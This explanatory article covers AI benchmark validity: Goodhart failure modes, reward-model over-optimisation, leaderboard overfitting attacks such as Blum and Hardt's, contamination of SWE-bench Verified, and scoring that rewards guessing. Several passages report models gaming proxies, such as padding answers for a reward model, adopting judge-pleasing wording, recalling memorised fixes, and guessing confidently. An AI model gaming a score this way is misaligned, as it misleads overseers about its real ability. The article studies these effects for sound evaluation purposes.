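AI models' scores on different tests can correlate for an even simpler reason, which is that their developer worked on all of the tested skills. Suppose a company has one team working on coding and another on knowledge. Its yearly models score 20, 50 and 80 in coding, and 40, 60 and 80 in knowledge. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, but only because both teams had another year and a larger budget each time. Human test-takers have no company trying to raise all their marks at once, so high correlations are weaker evidence of a general ability in models than in people.

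We can avoid the problem by adopting the "deflationary" reading of g that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe, on which g is merely shorthand for the fact that the scores correlate. Epoch's index can be read the same way, as a summary of how models have done on a certain collection of tests. It can be useful without corresponding to anything inside the models. This reading also avoids an old accusation of circularity, which the psychologist Edwin Boring summed up in 1923 by saying that intelligence is what the tests test. A summary of test scores can be defined by the tests without being circular. The problem returns when a company or a newspaper calls the same number "intelligence", because most people will take that word to mean much more.

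An experiment could help show whether models have a general ability, which more correlations can't do. A developer could train two models the same way, but leave computer code out of one model's training data. If that model scored lower only on coding, that would count against a shared ability. If it also scored lower on logic puzzles and planning, the skills must have something in common that training on code improves.

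## What optimisation does to an imperfect measure

Developers use benchmark scores to decide which models to keep and how to train the next ones. The more they optimise for a score, the more the benchmark's flaws matter. If a developer compares two models on a slightly faulty test, they will usually pick the better one. But if they compare thousands, or spend weeks training one model to do well on the test, they may end up with a model that scores well mainly because of the test's flaws.

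### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant sort these failures into four types (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) based on what makes the score diverge from the goal.

Regressional failure comes from noise. Every score partly reflects luck, so choosing the highest score selects for luck as well as ability. If a developer trains 1,000 versions of a model and releases the top scorer, that version is probably good, but the questions probably also happened to suit it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates are unlikely to be the best players. Manheim and Garrabrant think this type of failure is unavoidable, because any inexact measure diverges from the goal among the highest scores.

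Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes the score outside the range in which people saw it track the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in an automatic judge's training data, the judge may give higher scores to longer answers without limit. A model trained to maximise those scores will then write pages when one sentence is enough.

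The relationship between a measure and what it is meant to measure can also change at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind is stronger than they were built for. Benchmarks with mistakes in the answer key have a similar problem at high scores. If the key is wrong on 4 of 100 questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 96, and a model can score higher only by giving wrong answers that match the key.

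In causal failure, someone acts on the score, or on something connected to it, in a way that breaks the score's link with the goal. The wrapper that Hsia and colleagues built is a pure case, because it raised the scores of explanations without changing the explanations. Other cases are less blatant. Suppose some models do well on both a law test and a biology test because they are good at multiple-choice questions. A developer who trains a model on the format raises both scores. This may not make the model any worse, but its law score is now a poorer guide to what it knows about law.

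Adversarial failure involves a second party with its own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding them. An AI company acts like the breeders if it wants publicity more than an accurate ranking and trains on questions copied from a leaderboard's test. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe people who know which measure an official will use and, without needing a reward, arrange for their own favourites to score well on it.

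Different causes can produce the same symptoms, so a model's disappointing performance does not by itself show which of these types applies. If a model scores 90 on a benchmark and 80 on fresh questions of the same kind, its developer may have chosen it from many versions partly because of a lucky score, or may have trained it on the test. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore treat the four types as hypotheses, each of which needs evidence of its own mechanism.

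### How lucky is the winner?

The regressional case is simple enough to work out exactly. Suppose that

score = ability + noise

where ability and noise are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. On this scale, a system with an ability of 2 is better than about 98% of the others.

What should we expect of a system that scores 3? Ability and noise have the same distribution, and the score simply adds them, so on average they contribute equally. The system's expected ability is 1.5, and in general expected ability is half the score. When the variances differ, the rule that Gao and colleagues give becomes

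E(ability | score) = score × Var(ability) / (Var(ability) + Var(noise))

A longer test has less noise. If the noise has a variance of 1/4, expected ability is 80% of the score.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 systems and keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 is 3.24 on average. The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so the winning score averages 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.6. The winner's expected ability is half of this, 2.3.

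| Systems tested | Winner's score | Winner's ability | Ability of the best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Under these assumptions, as the developer tests more systems, the winner's score overstates its ability by more, but its ability also keeps rising. Further gains require testing many more systems, since going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only about 0.4 to the winner's ability.

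We can also use the calculation to predict how far the winner's score should fall on a second test. The new noise averages zero, so a winner that scored 4.6 should score about 2.3 next time. If winners chosen this way consistently fall much further, luck doesn't fully explain the drop.

*Embedded Agency* calls regressional failure the easiest type to beat, because we can correct for it with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on evidence. Here the correction is to halve every score, which doesn't change the ranking. A correction can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. For example, a system that scores 4 on a short test with a noise variance of 1 has an expected ability of 2, while one that scores 3 on a longer test with a noise variance of 1/4 has an expected ability of 2.4, so the second system is the better choice.

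### When extreme errors take over

Selection keeps working in this example because very large errors are so rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the case of heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed.

Suppose a system's score is the sum of its ability and independent noise, both standard normal. A score of 10 is then about 70 billion times as likely to come from an ability of 5 and noise of 5 as from an ability of 0 and noise of 10. High scorers therefore tend to have both high ability and a lot of noise in their favour.

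Now suppose that ability is still normally distributed, but the chance that the noise exceeds x is 1/x³ once x is large. The noise exceeds 10 in one system out of 1,000, while an ability above 5 occurs in only about one in 3.5 million. Nearly every system that scores above 10 therefore has ordinary ability and very large noise. The expected ability of those systems is about 0.3, and it falls to about 0.03 if we raise the threshold to 100.

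Kwa and colleagues proved the general result. If the noise is independent of ability and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the bar rises, the expected ability of the systems above it returns to the average for all systems. If the noise has a thin enough tail and ability has no upper limit, expected ability grows without limit instead. The outcome depends on how the two tails compare. If ability had the same heavy-tailed distribution as the noise, the argument from symmetry would still hold, and ability would account for half of every score on average.

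Errors in a percentage score can't be infinitely large, but a single extreme one can have the same effect. If 999 models score between 40 and 60 and another scores 100 because it saw the answer key, a developer who picks the top scorer will choose that model. Picking at random from the top fifty would work better.

Capping the score is an obvious remedy, and it works if extreme scores are always mistakes, but Kwa and colleagues point out that they are sometimes accurate. A share-trading program can make or lose a fortune, and if its reward is capped, a loss that has reached the cap can keep growing without lowering the reward any further.

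Thin tails aren't enough if the errors depend on ability. To adapt an example from the same paper, suppose a test measures very strong and very weak systems exactly, but adds normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 to the scores of middling systems, with abilities between −1 and 1. Almost every system that scores above 6 will be a middling one with a large positive error, because an ability of 6 is much rarer than a noise of 5 or more. This limitation is serious because Kwa and colleagues think that errors do depend on ability in practice.

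### Over-optimisation curves

Developers can optimise a score much harder by training a model to raise it. Many language models learn partly from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which they would prefer. Its predictions are a proxy for what people want. Over-optimisation means optimising such a proxy so far that the true quality of the answers starts to fall.

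Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022 with language models from the GPT-3 series. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which they called the "gold" model. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and used the gold model to score the results.

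They optimised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers get higher proxy scores.

To measure how far either method had moved the answers from the original model's, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if every answer is as likely as before, and it grows as the probabilities change. For best-of-n sampling, they calculated it as

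KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score R, measured from the original model's average, followed these two curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

The number α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Each method has its own α and β, which the researchers estimated from their results.

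If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for instance, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which corresponds to picking from about 1,400 answers and gives a gold score of 1.25. With 60,000 answers, the gold score falls to 1.16, even though the chosen answer's proxy score keeps rising. The gold score wouldn't return to its starting level until n reached about 200 billion. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues warn that this second formula probably fails for very small d, because it makes the gold score rise infinitely steeply there.

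The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training comparisons both led to better answers, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Making the language model larger didn't make the gold score peak earlier, which surprised the researchers, but they tried only two sizes. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a KL figure that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

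### Why quality falls

Independent normal noise can't explain the fall, because with such noise the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attributed part of the early gap between proxy and gold scores to regressional failure, and most of the later decline to extremal failure, as the answers become unlike those the proxy was trained on. They didn't expect adversarial failure, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

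Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of ordinary text looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for text with extremely high scores, but the best string they found was of little use to an optimiser. A model that produced it 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, at a KL divergence of more than 13. They concluded that the decline Gao and colleagues saw probably came from errors that depend on quality, meaning that the answers a proxy overrates most are also worse than average. A long, padded answer fits both explanations, since the proxy's training data contains few like it and its length makes it worse. Kwa and colleagues did not rule out heavier tails in OpenAI's own reward models.

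As a safeguard, developers often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the model's KL divergence from the original model, to keep its behaviour close to the original. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail completely if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed. A model could behave as before almost all the time but very occasionally produce an output with an extremely high reward. Its average reward would then be very high and its KL divergence close to zero, but its answers would be no better. In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, the penalty had much the same effect on quality as stopping the training early, although they suspected that this depended on their training settings.

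### What later work changed

*Direct preference optimisation*, which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, shows a similar decline as the KL divergence grows, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the improvement in quality is roughly proportional to

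√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. Its √K part agrees with the early rise that Gao and colleagues had found. The new part is the limit that the data sets.

The limit comes from the same mathematics as picking the best of 1,000 systems. The highest of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 ln n), and M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, so the data can support at most a choice among that many. If the number of comparisons is the limiting factor, doubling the improvement means multiplying ln M by four, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. Allowing more KL divergence than ln M supports brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation, although in the simplified model behind the formula, a suitable proxy can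 level off without a later fall.

True quality doesn't always rise and then fall, either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and others of methods that select among a model's outputs. The analysis found that, depending on the proxy's errors, true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The 2022 formulas are best read as a good description of certain reward models, and a developer with a different proxy can't assume that true quality will rise at first.

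### Overfitting a leaderboard

A benchmark can mislead even if all its questions are sound and its answer key is correct, because the questions are only a sample. Adaptive overfitting means fitting models to that sample by repeatedly using their scores on it. This is a risk for competition hosts such as Kaggle. Participants submit answers to questions whose correct answers Kaggle keeps secret, and a public leaderboard shows each submission's score on some of those questions.

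Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start with the easy case, in which participants fix all their submissions before seeing any scores. If there are k submissions and n questions, the probability that any score differs from the submission's true accuracy by more than ε is at most

2k × e^(−2nε²)

On a test of 4,000 questions, a single submission's score has at least a 95% chance of being within 2.1 percentage points of its true accuracy. For the same chance that all the scores are within the margin, the margin rises to 3.6 points for 1,000 submissions and 4.7 for a million. With k submissions and n questions, the error grows only as √(log k / n), so a large test set can accurately score a very large number of submissions if they are fixed in advance.

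This guarantee disappears once participants can use earlier scores to design later submissions. Blum and Hardt show how someone who knows nothing about the subject could climb a leaderboard of yes-or-no questions:

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the remaining lists give.

With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random lists, about 500 lists will score above 50% by luck, with an average of 50.6%. But each of these lists carries a little information about the secret answers, and a majority vote combines that information. The majority vote of three independent guessers who are each right 51% of the time is right 51.5% of the time. The majority vote of the 500 lists is right on about 61% of the leaderboard's questions. On any other questions it is right half the time, because the scores contain no information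 about those.

The final submission's score is therefore wrong by 11 points, three times the margin that covers 1,000 fixed submissions. The error from this attack grows as √(k/n), so four times as many submissions double it. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The public score climbed steadily, while the score on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to chance. Rounding scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle did, didn't prevent this, because the attack works as long as the rounding error is smaller than about 1/√n, or 0.016 here. Kaggle also limits how often people can submit, and decides the winner on questions that the public leaderboard never used.

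### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to give participants less feedback. Their Ladder mechanism shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise shows the previous best again. It also rounds new scores to the nearest multiple of the margin. If the margin is one point and the previous best is 80%, the participant still sees 80% after a submission that scores 80.6%, but sees 81% after one that scores 81.4%.

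With a margin of one point, a participant's displayed score can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions they make. A random list that scores 50.3% one day and 50.5% the next produces no usable signal. This keeps the number of possible histories of submissions and replies small enough for Blum and Hardt to apply the bound for fixed submissions to all of them at once. They proved that the displayed best score is very likely to stay within about

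(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

of the true best, up to a constant factor. The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm, whereas the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow with its square root.

The drawback is that a host needs about eight times as many test questions to halve the error in this bound. Blum and Hardt also proved that no mechanism can get the error below roughly √(log k / n). At that limit, four times as many questions would halve the error. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, narrowed the gap with a randomised version whose error shrinks as n^(−0.4), so halving it takes between five and six times as many questions.

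A host also has to choose the margin. Blum and Hardt's practical version of the Ladder sets it automatically, using a statistical test of whether the new submission is really better than the old best. Even when they strengthened the attack against this version, the Ladder's error was no larger than the luckiest of k random lists would produce. They then used it to rescore 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. The rankings barely changed, as they should have, since the contest had shown little overfitting.

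The Ladder protects a leaderboard less well when one person has many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts need about ten times as many. A company that tests many private variants of its model on one leaderboard could pose a similar problem. The paper still concludes that something like the Ladder is inevitable. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* describes another approach, which lets researchers check many models, each chosen in light of earlier results, against one test set while provably avoiding overfitting.

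Most benchmarks have never had such protection, and Hardt writes in his article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that they "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. So the √(k/n) error that an attacker can produce is a poor forecast of how much ordinary competitors will overfit.

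Several explanations are plausible. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who care only whether a new model clearly beats their last one are running the Ladder without knowing it. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points to the similarity between competing models. If two models give the same answers to nearly every question, testing both reveals little more about the test set than testing one. Neither effect would protect a benchmark from a participant or automated search that set out to exploit every small fluctuation in the scores.

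### Harmless, wasteful or harmful

Optimising a proxy is harmless when its errors don't affect which system wins. A test that gives every model five extra points is inaccurate, but as Wahi notes, a constant error leaves the ranking unchanged. Independent, thin-tailed noise affects which system wins and wastes part of the effort, but a developer who selects harder still gets a better system on average.

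El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish two versions of the law. In the weak version, over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, and in the strong version it is harmful. They proved that which version applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal, and that long tails favour the strong version. Kwa and colleagues' theorem describes a case of the weak version, in which extreme selection does no better than picking at random.

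Wahi reports an example of wasted optimisation in a system that used an AI judge to improve its own written instructions. A change in wording raised the share of explanations that the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had picked up vocabulary that the judge tended to accept, but it was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

Optimisation becomes harmful when the behaviour that raises the score also makes the work worse. In another incident that Wahi describes, corrupted labels led the optimisation process to remove correct compliance rules from the instructions. The padded answers that a reward model scores highly are another example, because shorter ones would have served readers better.

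How far a system has moved from its starting point is only a rough guide to the danger. Wahi points out that a large change can be safe if the score stays accurate in that direction, while a small one can reach a nearby exploit. Developers therefore need some other evidence of quality to know when to stop optimising. Gao and colleagues could find the peak of their curves because they had a gold model to check against. The proxy's own scores kept improving as quality declined.

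## How developers raise scores without raising ability

A benchmark score can rise without any improvement in the model's ability. The model may have been trained on the test questions or on others in the same format. Its developer may have tested many versions and published only the best score, or given its own model more time and better tools than rival models had. Many scoring rules also reward guessing. Most of this doesn't require cheating, which makes it harder to detect and prevent.

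### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination is hard to avoid because language models learn largely from text on the web, where researchers also publish most benchmarks. The most direct check is to test models on new questions in the same style, as Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did for GSM8K in 2024. Human writers produced about 1,200 new grade-school math problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models, and the researchers matched them to the originals in difficulty. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, put the largest gaps between GSM8K and GSM1k scores at 8 points. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause. The strongest models of the time showed little or no gap.

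A gap of 8 points can easily change the order of a leaderboard. But a model that falls from 80% to 72% can still solve most grade-school arithmetic problems, so even the largest gaps on GSM1k didn't make the original scores meaningless.

An easier check for contamination is to change something that shouldn't affect the score, such as the order of the answer options. Sharma and Chopra cite a study in which reordering the options lowered accuracy on MMLU by up to 13%. A model that has memorised "the answer is C" will go wrong when the right answer moves to A. A model that simply favours certain letters will too, so such a drop does not prove contamination.

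### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, which was for some time the standard test of whether a model could repair real software. Each of its 500 tasks is a problem that someone reported and a programmer fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. The fix must pass every test to count.

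OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version to remove the unfair ones. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

First, many of the tests reject correct work. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function called "get_annotation". That name is not in the problem description, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another, the description covers only one of the three bugs that the tests check for.

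OpenAI chose problems that o3 struggled with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That figure represents 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. A perfect programmer who couldn't guess the unstated requirements would score about 84%. The best models had gone from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so they were close to that limit.

The second reason is contamination, and the faulty tests make it worse. Once a model has solved nearly all the fair problems, it can raise its score mainly by remembering how the original programmers solved the rest. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later release of the software had added a parameter with that name.

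OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns per problem, varying its approach to draw out memorized material. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's fix, including the line numbers, from the task's ID number alone.

This proves that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how many points they gained. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but did not measure the total effect. Its argument is strongest for the last few points below the limit. It gives much less reason to dismiss the earlier rise in scores, and OpenAI says that the benchmark gave a strong signal at first.

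OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found less contamination. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A model can still score above 70% because some of the broken tasks have tests that check so little that an incomplete fix passes. Others are impossible to pass, so the faults both raise and lower scores, and nobody can correct for them by adding a fixed number of points. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

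### Familiar problems in unfamiliar languages

Sharma and Chopra tested the limits of what models had learned by giving them easy problems in programming languages they had hardly seen. They wrote 80 problems, ranging from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to solve them in five "esoteric" languages, whose syntax is deliberately strange. Brainfuck has only eight commands, Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like the script of a play.

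All five languages can express any algorithm that Python can, but there is far less code in them to learn from. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, has about 685,000 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare. The languages also have almost no commercial use, so developers have little reason to train models on them.

The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, with the documentation in the prompt, the highest score was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98, a language whose instructions sit on a two-dimensional grid. It had up to five rounds of feedback from running its code. No model solved a problem in these languages above the easiest of the four difficulty levels. Giving the models three solved examples added only 0.8 points on average.

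The languages are also hard by design, so the 89-point gap isn't an estimate of contamination. A good Python programmer with a manual and five tries might struggle to count prime numbers in Brainfuck. Lack of training data doesn't fully predict the results, either. GPT-5.4 did better in Befunge-98, which has 86 tagged projects, than in Brainfuck, which has over 20 times as many. A perfect score in Python didn't mean these models could write programs in any language they had a manual for, but that isn't evidence that they had memorised the 80 Python solutions.

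### Practising for the exam

A developer can also train a model on the kind of question a benchmark asks, without using any of the benchmark's own questions. For MMLU, that could mean training on thousands of other multiple-choice questions. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt named this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), and they don't consider it malpractice. This training raises scores because every test partly measures familiarity with its format. Since it uses no copied questions, searching the training data for them won't reveal it.

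Researchers compared more than 50 open models, divided into those trained before and after November 2023. Among models trained with similar amounts of computing power, the newer ones did clearly better on MMLU and GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using multiple-choice questions for MMLU and maths problems for GSM8K, and tested them all again. The older models gained much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' advantage essentially disappeared. This suggests that the advantage had not come from better ways to train models.

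Suppose model A scores 62 and model B scores 50. The correction is to train both on the same practice questions, after which A scores 64 and B scores 63. Most of A's 12-point lead came from having practised already, so the remaining one-point lead is a better estimate of how much more A knows.

Results on two other benchmarks support this explanation. Testers usually score them by checking which complete answer a model assigns the highest probability, so the model never has to pick a letter. In that form, the newer models had no clear advantage over older ones. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as lettered multiple choice, the newer models scored higher.

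Outsiders can rarely apply this correction to the leading closed models, because they can't freely retrain them. It is also the wrong comparison for someone who will use a model exactly as its developer released it. They want to know how well the model performs now, and the practice it has had is part of what they are paying for. This is a good reason to give models practice at fixing bugs, which many customers want done, but a poor one for practice on multiple-choice questions, which hardly anyone needs a model to answer outside a test.

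### Publishing the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question and picks the better of two answers from unnamed models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues showed that a few companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the results they liked. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4 in 2025. The public leaderboard did not show such tests, so the researchers collected results from the site over several months and identified private models partly by asking them who had made them.

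Choosing the top scorer rewards luck as well as quality, but luck has only a modest effect when there are enough votes. If 27 equally good versions each received 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the luckiest would score about 13 rating points too high. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, so 13 points matters only between models with close ratings.

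Singh and colleagues also objected to how the site shared its data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. Companies can use this data to train models on the kinds of questions visitors ask. In the researchers' experiment, such training more than doubled a model's win rate on a test of Arena-style questions.

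The Arena's operators replied that any developer may submit private versions, and that testing helps companies release the version people prefer. They also said that the paper's simulations exaggerated the benefit, and that a released model keeps collecting new votes, which reduce the effect of a lucky early score.

The operators are right that fresh votes correct for luck, but fresh votes won't correct for a version that won because visitors like its cheerful tone or long answers, since the next visitors will like them too. Its rating will accurately measure its popularity but will be a worse guide to its ability. Singh and colleagues asked the site to limit the number of private versions and to stop companies from withdrawing scores, which would at least let readers see how many attempts lay behind a result. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard,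 but that doesn't weaken the case for publishing the number of attempts.

A company can also publish scores for one version of a model and release another. Meta reportedly did this with Llama 4 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*). Meta denied artificially boosting the scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

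### Unequal conditions

Most leading models now have an effort setting, which controls how much reasoning they do before they answer. This setting can affect a score more than the choice of model does. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version of its Intelligence Index in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort, at a cost of $0.98 per task, and 58 at maximum effort, at $10.04. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at maximum effort for $1.27. Claude led by 3 points when both models used maximum effort, but for a customer with $1.27 to spend per task, GPT-6.1 Sol led by 20.

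Tools make a similar difference. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and feeds it the results of its actions. Forlini reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the standard one. Both results are valid, but only the 63% can be compared with other models' results on the standard harness.

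An independent tester can shift scores by improving its test setup. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, models' results improved significantly in February 2026 when the group upgraded its harness, test environments and limits on text length. Developers had also been leaving out tasks that wouldn't run on their systems, so OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 problems and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. These omissions matter much less. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks itself, and calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and probably by far less.

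The number of attempts can also make two scores incomparable. If a model has a 40% chance of solving each problem, it will score about 40% on its first attempts. If a problem counts as solved when any of five independent attempts succeeds, the expected score is

1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%

Repeated attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to fail on the same problems each time. In one of Sharma and Chopra's tests, GPT-5.4 solved 5.0% of the Befunge-98 problems with one attempt each and 8.8% with eight. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, eight would have raised the score to 34%. Allowing extra attempts is reasonable when the user can easily check which one worked, as with code that either runs or crashes, but misleading when the user would have to pick the right answer out of eight without help.

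The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed how much these choices can change a published comparison. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that several figures had changed within hours. On a set of very difficult maths problems, Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, but the score given for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Astra's published lead therefore went from about 10 points to 20 and then to 15.

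OpenAI told Forlini that most results vary by a few points depending on the exact version, harness and run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models, so the episode is weak evidence of deliberate bias. But one revised score, for an older OpenAI model on a cybersecurity test, more than doubled because it came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy.

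### Marks for guessing

Many benchmarks give one mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p marks on average and declining earns none. A model therefore maximizes its expected score by answering every question, however unsure it is.

On a test of 100 questions with four options each, a model that knows 60 of the answers and declines to answer the rest scores 60. A model that knows 50 and guesses the other 50 at random scores 62.5 on average. The second model ranks higher even though it knows less and gives about 37 wrong answers.

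A penalty for errors can fix this. Let t be the confidence that we want a model to have before it answers, and let each wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) marks. The average gain from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. If t is 50%, a wrong answer costs one mark, so A still scores 60 and B falls to 25. If t is 90%, a wrong answer costs nine marks. The American SAT exam for years deducted a quarter of a mark for errors on questions with five options. That is the penalty for a t of 20%, which makes a blind guess worth exactly nothing.

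A model needs to know the penalty for a wrong answer to decide sensibly whether to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that benchmarks state the confidence threshold in their instructions.

AA-Omniscience, a factual test by Artificial Analysis, penalises errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which matches the penalty for a confidence threshold (t) of 50%. When the test came out, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The firm argued that scoring without a penalty had given developers a reason to make their models attempt every question.

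The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. The autumn 2026 figures for GPT-6.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

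| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

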